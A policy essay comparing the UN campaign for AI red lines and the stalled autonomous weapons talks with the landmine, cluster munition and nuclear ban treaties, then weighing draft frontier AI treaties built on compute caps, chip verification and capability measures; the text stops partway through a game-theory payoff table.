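The call asks for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on systems that copy themselves without permission. They do not endorse any particular list and leave that decision to scientists and diplomats.

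They also describe a much easier way to meet the deadline. Their answers to common questions suggest that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly could begin work on a resolution "inviting negotiations", or ministers from a group of willing states could launch treaty talks. Neither step would enforce anything. Reports of the Secretary-General's deadline also confused concluding an agreement with launching talks, but here the organisers themselves give both versions.

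By 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments did not appear to have agreed on red lines or taken either of the smaller steps. The organisers had held six workshops in five countries and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants kept raising the same six areas of risk, including autonomous weapons. This is useful preparation, but most of the progress the organisers report consists of meetings and statements of support.

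The nearest thing to a government initiative was a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from the leaders of Finland and Norway, Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre. A Finnish minister said that a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which is still some way from a decision to negotiate.

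The short timetable is probably not to blame, since the red lines campaign's call gave governments about fifteen months and Canada had given them fourteen. But Canada also had a conference to invite them to and a single, familiar weapon to ban. The campaign had neither, and its subject is harder to define. The OECD site's essay says that a ban on "power-seeking" by an AI system would need a test to distinguish it from ordinary efficiency, such as asking for more computing power to finish a task. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. The essay also concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line.

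These are serious problems, but I doubt that solving them would have been enough. The expert group settled its definition in September 2026 and still did not get a negotiating mandate in November. The red lines campaign, like Guterres before it, lacks a government or group of governments prepared to open negotiations on a fixed day and carry on without those who object.

### Is a missed date worth setting?

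A deadline attracts attention because it gives reporters a reason to write about a slow process and campaigners a standard to hold governments to. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Secretary-General's timetable "bold", and three years later news agencies were still measuring the Geneva outcome against it.

AI diplomacy no longer lacks attention, however. According to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. Most of that increase must be due to the technology itself. A deadline that only draws more attention will not achieve much.

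The damage to credibility is harder to measure. No government seems to have cited the missed 2026 date as a reason to ignore later ones, and diplomats always knew that Guterres could not enforce it. The greater danger is probably that supporters lower the target as the date approaches and then treat a small step as success. Governments that want to avoid a treaty can learn from this that they only have to wait. The red lines campaign faces the same risk because it could say the deadline had been met if a resolution invited negotiations.

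For these reasons, a deadline seems worth setting when those who set it can take the next step themselves. For example, a group of governments could promise to publish, by a certain date, the red lines they would accept, and no objector could stop them.

Guterres has already set another deadline of the weaker kind. At the Barbados summit, two days after the Geneva conference ended, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for the risks of AI within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), wrote that he had asked them to "begin discussions" on one. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have about eleven months to find out whether governments think he asked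 them for a framework or only for talks.

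## Can a treaty work without the major powers?

Campaigners who want to move the autonomous weapons talks out of the CCW cite three treaties as precedents: the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017). In each case, supporters left a forum that required consensus, opened their own negotiations, and within two years agreed on a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Members of the landmine and cluster munition treaties have destroyed large stockpiles and cleared a great deal of land. It is much harder to establish whether these treaties restrain countries outside them. Several members have left since 2025 because they fear Russia, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban.

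### Getting around the veto

The landmine ban followed a disappointing review conference. In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them, although the UN refugee agency, UNICEF and the ICRC had all called for a ban. That October, 75 governments that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada set its fourteen-month deadline for a treaty.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how Canada and ten partner governments kept opponents from taking over the talks. A government could take part in the Ottawa conference only if it endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. To participate fully in the final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, it had to sign another declaration committing it to negotiate the treaty by the end of the year. Governments that would not sign could attend as observers.

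Delegates in Oslo never had to use their two-thirds voting rule, but it limited what an objector could achieve. The United States wanted a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. Under consensus, it could have blocked any agreement that left them out. Because the other delegations in Oslo could outvote it, the United States had to persuade them, and it failed to do so.

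Norway used much the same method for cluster munitions. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, a few months after Israel had used the weapons heavily in Lebanon, several states refused to negotiate a protocol on them. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start a separate process. Norway and its partners (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru) wrote the drafts themselves and revised them after each conference, without the square brackets used in Geneva. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin by acclamation.

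The nuclear ban grew out of frustration with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges its members to pursue disarmament and whose review conferences also work by consensus. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. After the 2015 review conference failed to agree on a final declaration, 138 states voted in the General Assembly to set up a working group, and in 2016, 123 voted to convene a negotiating conference. Delegates negotiated the text in only four weeks of meetings in 2017. One state voted against it, which would have blocked it under a consensus rule, and another abstained.

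| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum that failed | CCW | CCW | Non-Proliferation Treaty reviews |
| Convener of the new talks | Canada | Norway | UN General Assembly |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote |
| Time to an agreed text | Under a year from Canada's invitation | 15 months from the first conference | Under a year from the Assembly's vote |
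| Membership in late 2026 | 162 parties | 112 parties | 101 states that have joined or are joining |
| Powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the nuclear talks went quickly partly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away and the delegates who came mostly agreed on the aim. The declarations that governments had to sign before the landmine and cluster munition negotiations also limited opponents' involvement. The absence of the major powers therefore helped supporters finish on time and keep the bans strict.

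### What the members gave up

A state that joins the landmine treaty must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its mined land within ten. By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Clearance has been much slower. Of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been working on clearance for twenty years or more. Even so, Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

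Members of the cluster munitions treaty have finished destroying their declared stockpiles. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) counts 42 members that destroyed 1.49 million of the weapons, containing 179 million smaller bombs. No member is confirmed to have used, made or transferred cluster munitions after joining.

This record makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because governments that expected to need the weapons had good reason not to join. But that cannot fully explain the record, since the 42 governments had owned these weapons and could have kept them. UN News (2025) also reported that eighteen countries had stopped producing cluster munitions and that all of them except Argentina had become parties.

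Eighteen countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, up from seventeen a year earlier. Landmine Monitor lists twelve such countries for landmines, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them in 2025.

Casualty figures are a poor guide to what the treaties achieved, because a few wars account for so much of the total. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 the year before and the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Myanmar had 1,891 of these casualties and Syria 1,602, together just over half the total, and neither country has joined the landmine treaty. But many members also have casualties, caused by old minefields and by armed groups that no treaty among states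 binds directly. Improvised mines, which these groups often make, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type.

Cluster munition casualties vary even more from year to year. They reached at least 1,172 in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). The 2025 total was 1,063, up nearly 240% on 2024 according to MAG (2026), a mine clearance charity. Ukraine accounted for 927 of those casualties. Neither Russia nor Ukraine had joined the treaty, so it could have prevented these casualties only by making the weapon disreputable.

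A major power can also help a treaty without joining it. In 2024 the United States was still among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work. In February 2025 it froze foreign aid, which disrupted the clearing of cluster munitions in several regions, particularly Southeast Asia. Because it had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty or the Convention on Cluster Munitions, it had no treaty duty to help other countries clear their land.

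### How stigma is supposed to restrain outsiders

Supporters of these treaties expect stigma to change what the major powers do, though they do not expect those powers to sign soon. If most governments treat a weapon as illegitimate, a state that uses it faces condemnation and trouble with allies whose soldiers may not assist, and it finds fewer companies willing to make the parts. *Klasebomber drepte og såret over 900 mennesker i Ukraina i fjor* (2026), in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, describes the aim of the cluster munitions ban as making the weapon so disreputable that even states outside the treaty would stop using it.

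Suppose a government uses a weapon whenever its military benefit is greater than the political damage from using it, and the stigma created by a treaty raises that damage from 1 to 4. A government that puts the benefit at 3 will now give up the weapon, but one that is fighting for survival and puts it at 10 will still use it. Stigma should therefore restrain states mostly in wars where they have other options.

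American conduct fits this fairly well. Bonnie Docherty, writing for Just Security (2023), credited stigma for the United States not having used cluster munitions since 2003, apart from one attack in Yemen. But the United States may have held back mainly for military reasons. It spent much of that time fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, and a weapon that scatters bombs over a wide area is of little use against them.

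Later US arms transfers to Ukraine are harder to reconcile with a strong stigma. Docherty wrote in May 2023 that NATO states had rejected Ukraine's requests for cluster munitions. The United States began supplying them that July and had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. The United States also announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, apparently reversing a moratorium on exports that dated from 1992. The moratorium began five years before the landmine treaty existed, so its adoption can't be credited to the treaty.

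Israel's behaviour is mixed evidence that the treaty influences countries outside it. Israel is not a party, yet in 2020 it announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions. In September 2025, however, it took on a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) cites protests by Israel and Cambodia, another non-party, as evidence of stigma. Both were protesting about alleged cluster munition attacks on them. But a country under attack will object to its enemy's weapons whatever it thinks of them in general, so the protests show at most that both governments expected other countries to care.

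Thailand's use of the weapons against Cambodia in 2025 is stronger evidence against the stigma argument than their use in Ukraine. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, so under the model stigma should have little effect there. Thailand was fighting a limited border conflict, in which the political consequences should have mattered more.

Most of the published evidence on stigma comes from campaigners, who run the monitoring and want the treaties to succeed. Even a neutral researcher would find the effect hard to measure, since nobody can count the attacks a government considered and decided against. Stigma has probably had some effect on production and everyday military planning, but it has not reliably stopped governments from using the weapons in war.

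### The withdrawals by Russia's neighbours

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It also left the landmine treaty, as did Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland. All five cited the security situation in their region. The last exit, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026.

The landmine treaty's withdrawal clause encouraged these governments to leave early. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict ends. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave before one happens. Ukraine was already at war, so instead of withdrawing, it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. According to ABC News, Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

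Finland's return to mines shows how a weapon's perceived value can change. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes the return to several factors, including politics in Finland and the United States, but above all to what Finland had learned about Russian strategy and tactics from the war in Ukraine. In October 2026 Finland was planning to buy one million mines from domestic producers for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026).

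The five countries made up only 3% of the landmine treaty's 166 members in 2025, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. After the five left and Lebanon joined, the treaty had 162 members. But the ban had become riskier for the five than for most other members, so their departure is a better indication of how strong the treaty is than the membership figure. They left because of the actions of Russia, which is outside the treaty. Any treaty without a major power has this weakness, since the members closest to that power may decide that complying has become too dangerous.

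Fahad Amed, a legal adviser at the ICRC, warned against accepting that reasoning. He told AFP that if governments decide some banned weapons are acceptable after all, it is unclear whether they would stop short of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. So far the withdrawals have not extended to those weapons, though Lithuania left both treaties within a year.

The treaty still affects Finland, even though Finland has left it. Sweden remains a member and interprets the ban on assisting others strictly, so its forces cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish mines. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports that this creates legal risks for Swedish soldiers serving in NATO's forces in Finland. Because the two armies cooperate closely, these restrictions also affect Finland, and they are perhaps the clearest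 current example of a treaty burdening a state outside it.

### A ban without anyone to disarm

The nuclear ban has a more basic problem, which is that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are joining. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all stayed out, as have the countries that rely on American nuclear protection, including the NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Nearly every member had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the ban required little further restraint from them.

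The nuclear weapons ban treaty did add duties to help victims and clean up contaminated land. At its first review conference, which ended in New York in early December 2026, governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Members can do this work without the nuclear powers, though money from the countries that carried out the tests would make it easier.

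So far, the nuclear powers' conduct shows little sign of stigma, though supporters can argue that it takes longer to develop than the five years since the treaty entered into force. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and the two governments have not replaced it.

### The case for a separate process on autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should follow these examples. Supporters could hold independent talks, as Canada and Norway had done, or ask the General Assembly to convene a conference. Either way, it wanted participants to commit from the start to creating new law, decide by vote, set a deadline, and include campaigners, UN agencies and a wide range of states. Governments that were not ready could stay away and join later.

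The independent route gives the organisers more control over who takes part and lets campaigners into more of the negotiations. In the nuclear talks, by contrast, delegates excluded campaigners and the ICRC from the closed meetings on the final text. The Assembly offers an existing budget and secretariat, but opponents can attend and vote because governments do not have to accept the goal first.

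Human Rights Watch complained that the CCW had no deadlines, which is no longer true. But its main prediction, that the CCW would not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, has held for four more years.

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons also has enough support for negotiations to begin. More states already back one than endorsed the declaration that opened Norway's process in February 2007 (46) or attended the Ottawa conference (75). But supporters lack a government prepared to lead the negotiations, as Canada and Norway did.

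The usual reply, that a treaty without the producers would bind only willing states, is correct about the direct effect. Russia would not have signed, so such a treaty would not have protected the three people a Russian drone killed in Zaporizhzhia. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, recommend a process like Norway's but concede that the result would not immediately bind the largest military powers. They expect the standards to spread anyway and say that the cluster munitions ban imposed "real reputational costs" on users, but they do not measure them.

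A treaty that bound only willing states would still help. Many of its supporters are potential buyers of autonomous weapons, and their promise not to buy the prohibited types would shrink the market even if no producer joined. Members would also have to work out what human control requires in practice, which the CCW has avoided. Armies that operate with them would have to take those requirements into account, as Finland now does with Sweden.

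A treaty without the major powers could weaken the talks in Geneva, because governments that had their own treaty might put less effort into the CCW, where the United States, Russia and China still take part. In 2011, members of the cluster munitions ban helped to reject a weaker CCW protocol, which left the largest stockpilers with no new limits.

### When such treaties have worked

The landmine and cluster munition bans succeeded most clearly with weapons that people can count. Officials can watch an army destroy its stockpile and record the number, and unexploded bombs in a field show which weapon was used. Whether a weapon acted autonomously depends on its software, which wreckage may not reveal, as in Libya. This makes it difficult to stigmatise a government for using autonomous weapons, because nobody may be able to prove that it did.

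Members also found it easier to give up weapons their armies valued little. For two decades, most European governments thought they could defend themselves without mines, and the ones that changed their minds left the treaty. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, have become more useful each year because of jamming in Ukraine. A treaty that restricted only the types armies value least, such as those designed to hunt people without supervision, would have a better chance of keeping its members.

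Victims helped to win both bans. Phongsavath Manitong of Laos lost an arm and his sight at sixteen, when a cluster munition exploded decades after the war as he walked home from school. Survivors like him sat in on the negotiations, which made it hard for delegates to treat the harm as theoretical. People injured by an autonomous drone may not know that a machine chose them, and their injuries look the same as those from a piloted drone.

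Finally, both bans brought benefits that did not depend on every state joining. When Croatia finished clearing its minefields in March 2026, its farmers were safer whatever Russia did. If seven of ten countries with equally dangerous minefields clear their land, about 70% of the danger is gone. But if seven of ten countries drop out of an arms race, the other three may go on racing just as fast, and the seven may be less safe than before. Limits on autonomous weapons would have some of both effects. A country that gives up self-targeting drones spares the civilians its own army might have hit by mistake, but it gets no protection from its neighbour's drones and may find them harder to fight.

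## How far does the comparison with frontier AI hold?

The Geneva talks are a fair guide to how governments bargain, but a weaker guide to what they could achieve on frontier AI. Training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count, whereas they often can't tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one. A government that fears losing control of AI also has a selfish reason to hold back, while an army with good drones does not. But counting chips becomes less effective as training methods improve, and the selfish reason applies only if governments believe they could lose control.

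### What the treaty drafts ask for

Most drafts limit the computing power used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic calculation by a chip.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the strictest detailed version. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft bans any training run above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban would cover training runs as large as those used for models near the frontier in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

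*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes letting development continue under supervision. National AI safety institutes would choose a threshold and audit every model above it. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes a computing cap as given and asks how it should end. None of the eight earlier agreements in Finke's survey, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, defines the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Finke proposes that a new organisation work out during the first five years what would make it safe to raise the cap.

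| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above $10^{24}$ operations, and restrictions on research | Audits above a threshold, with power to pause | A cap on training, raised in steps |
| Checks | Declared chip sites, inspections, whistleblowers, national intelligence | Audits, records of chip sales, remote monitoring, inspections | Much as in Scher's draft, but with no power to switch off a rival's chips |
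| Members | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Must include the United States and China | NATO states and China |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters | No exit terms among the provisions | 4 months' notice; a five-year term that members may extend by two |

The two notice periods reflect different fears. Finke worries that a country outside the treaty could suddenly catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke wants members to be free to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues worry more that one departure would restart the race. Under their draft, a state that leaves must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and other members may still sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb its AI facilities. Finland, by contrast, could leave the landmine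 treaty and then buy mines. It is hard to imagine either great power agreeing in advance to disarm before leaving.

While delegates were meeting in Geneva, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) published a fourth proposal in two parts. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on 17 November, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later, argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. These are separate claims about interests and verification, and neither would be easy to make about autonomous weapons.

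### Fewer states and firms matter

Autonomous weapons spread easily because their parts are cheap, whereas frontier AI depends on a much narrower supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC uses.

A frontier AI treaty also depends on only a few governments. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. This makes a frontier AI treaty easier to imagine than one on autonomous weapons. Russia, which resisted longest in Geneva, is not one of the governments whose consent is essential.

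But if a frontier AI treaty depends on two states, either can block it. Canada and Norway could lead treaties without the major powers because a cleared minefield is safer whatever Russia does. A frontier AI treaty without the United States would leave out the leading developers, so bypassing a veto, as states did on landmines, would achieve much less.

The number of organisations the treaty covers also grows quickly as the limit falls. Scher's draft requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that many. Two governments could agree on the rule, but they would then have to apply it to many organisations nowhere near the frontier.

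### Can anyone check compliance?

Autonomy can be a software setting that may leave no trace in a drone's wreckage, whereas large chip clusters are physical objects with delivery records and electricity bills. Under Scher's draft, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into declared sites and list the chips, by serial number where possible. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

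A rough calculation shows how visible a training run would be. An H100 can perform about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. If a developer gets half of that in practice and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip contributes about $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

| Size of training run | H100 chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ operations | 2 or 3 |
| $10^{24}$ operations | About 230 |
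| $10^{25}$ operations | About 2,300 |
| $10^{26}$ operations | About 23,000 |

It would be hard to hide 23,000 chips from a foreign intelligence service, but much easier to hide 230. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for clusters so low because the owner of an undeclared 16-chip cluster would need about four years to reach $10^{24}$ operations.

The contrast with drones holds best if dangerous models need enormous training runs, but evidence from Anthropic weakens that assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.

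A cap at $10^{26}$ operations would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that figure as its threshold for reporting to the government. The European Union's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is ten times lower, at $10^{25}$. Counting chips would still have been useful, because even a training run at half the cap would occupy nearly 12,000 H100s for 100 days.

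The trend is more troubling for a treaty than the figure for any one year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. If $C_0$ is the computing power that a capability needs today and $g$ is the yearly gain, the requirement after $t$ years is

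$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}.$$

A model that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take $10^{22}$ once methods had become a hundred times more efficient, which would happen after about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. A 16-chip cluster could then train the model in about two weeks without breaking any rule, unless the members had lowered the thresholds. Both dates fall within Finke's five-year term, and Finke says that a computing cap alone won't pause progress.

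For this reason Scher's draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient. This raises the problem of checking software again. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and track where specialists work. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new method unnoticed. This part of a frontier AI treaty would be about as hard to verify as a limit on autonomy in drones.

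The two parts may support each other more than this suggests. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, a government that controls chips also slows the discoveries that would undermine those controls. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, and drafters shouldn't rely on it.

Locating the chips does not show what they are doing, either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware safeguards, discuss adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had been used for, or refuse forbidden work. Rivals who distrusted each other could each supply one of two processors and require their outputs to match. Inspectors would also take samples from the factory. If they examined one device in a thousand, and a cheat had altered 1,000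 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

This is a plausible engineering programme, but it needs an agreed design and new or refitted chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider hardware-based checks the least feasible of four methods, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial records.

Politics could also stop a good inspection system from working. Scher's draft allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, but only if the governing council agrees by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, as both would probably do anyway. Even so, a frontier AI treaty would start with far better ways to check compliance than the CCW has.

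### What exactly would the treaty limit?

Negotiators in Geneva spend so much time on definitions partly because engineers can add autonomy to existing weapons. Pakistan and Palestine have used this to argue against waiting for a definition, while India says that states can't regulate what they haven't defined. Laura Bruun of SIPRI points out in a post for the ICRC that earlier treaties did not always define a class of weapon. Some prohibit a function, such as a mine detonating when a person comes near. Others prohibit an effect, such as permanent blindness, or a use, such as dropping incendiary weapons on a town.

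Drafters of a frontier AI treaty can't easily borrow these solutions. They fear an effect that nobody has yet seen, and a ban that applied only after it occurred would be useless. Scher's draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No laboratory could safely test a model against that definition. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training that exceeds its limits on the number of operations as an attempt to build superintelligence, so in practice those limits replace the definition.

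Negotiators can compromise on a number and revise it later more easily than they can a phrase such as "meaningful human control". In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons without having to agree on what makes a bomb too destructive. Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in AI proposals range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some researchers want to review the threshold every couple of months. Diplomats who needed three years to agree on "elements" could not do that, so Scher's draft lets an official change the limits immediately for up to thirty days.

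The weakness of the number is that it measures what goes into a model instead of what the model can do. In late November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested limits based on results. They wanted AI developers to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words or word fragments,

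$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th one before seeing it. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks. The objection makes sense, since a model can become much better at breaking into computers without becoming better at predicting the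 next word in a newspaper article.

Frontier AI is therefore no easier to define than autonomous weapons, and may be harder, because the technology changes faster and the most convenient measures are only loosely related to the danger. But OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about something both companies can calculate, whereas delegates in Geneva spent years on whether to keep the word "lethal", which no measurement could have settled. A treaty could also combine several measures, so that a developer who gamed one would still be subject to the others. Scholefield and colleagues allow for this by using computing power as the first filter, followed by audits.

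### How much private companies control

Limits on a weapon bind a government's own armed forces, but a frontier AI treaty would have to bind some of the world's richest companies. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. Chip makers would also object. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a China Focus essay on US–China trade, notes that Intel, Qualcomm and other American chip makers earned more in China than at home. Their trade association warned publicly that export controls could damage the industry.

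Scher's draft would require still more of these companies. A developer with a run above $10^{22}$ operations would have to show its training code and data to the treaty's technical staff, and a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for an American run. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they could still remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

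All this makes a frontier AI treaty harder to carry out than limits on weapons that armies own, but not impossible. Chesterman emphasises that states still control the companies' markets, infrastructure and supplies, and states have made private industry comply with treaties before. The United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the chemical weapons ban to its firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over chip clusters using its power to acquire private property with compensation.

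Private ownership makes frontier AI easier to monitor than weapons in one respect. Armies hide their procurement from rivals, but many AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies. Scholefield and colleagues would require those companies to identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses, much as banks must report on their clients. A regulator can demand these records without inspecting a military base. This advantage would shrink if governments moved frontier training into secret state facilities, which Scher and colleagues think becomes more likely the longer a treaty takes.

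### Who is harmed if restraint fails?

When an autonomous drone attacks the wrong target, the victims usually live in another country. The government that sent it may face criticism, but it keeps whatever military advantage the drone brings. This is a large part of why the Geneva talks are difficult. Bruun finds that nothing seems to have influenced past weapons treaties more than national interests and strategic concerns.

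If people lost control of a very capable AI system, the country that built it would suffer along with the rest. That gives even a selfish government a reason for restraint, and it is the most important difference between frontier AI and autonomous weapons. It favours a frontier AI treaty, but only for governments that take the danger seriously. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop.

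The benefits of frontier AI, however, make a treaty harder to reach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI can greatly increase a state's power. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because countries would lose cures, inventions and enormous wealth. Countries did not have to give up medical cures to ban landmines.

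Unlike the landmine and cluster munition bans, a frontier AI treaty would also have no survivors to speak for it, because the catastrophe it is meant to prevent hasn't happened. Scholefield and colleagues think the public may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report smaller incidents.

### When a race becomes a coordination problem

Researchers disagree about what kind of game the two countries are playing. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models it as a prisoner's dilemma, the game that holdout states describe in Geneva, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls it a stag hunt instead. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each will hunt the stag if he expects the other to do the same.

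A small example shows how these views differ. It uses the earlier numbers for autonomous weapons: racing alone is worth 4 points, mutual restraint 3, a race between both 2, and holding back alone 1. It also assumes that if either country races, there is a probability $p$ that people lose control of AI, in which case each country loses 20 points, whoever caused it. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. With $p = 0.1$, each country's expected loss is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ points in every case except mutual restraint. Each cell gives the American result first and the Chinese result second.

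| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

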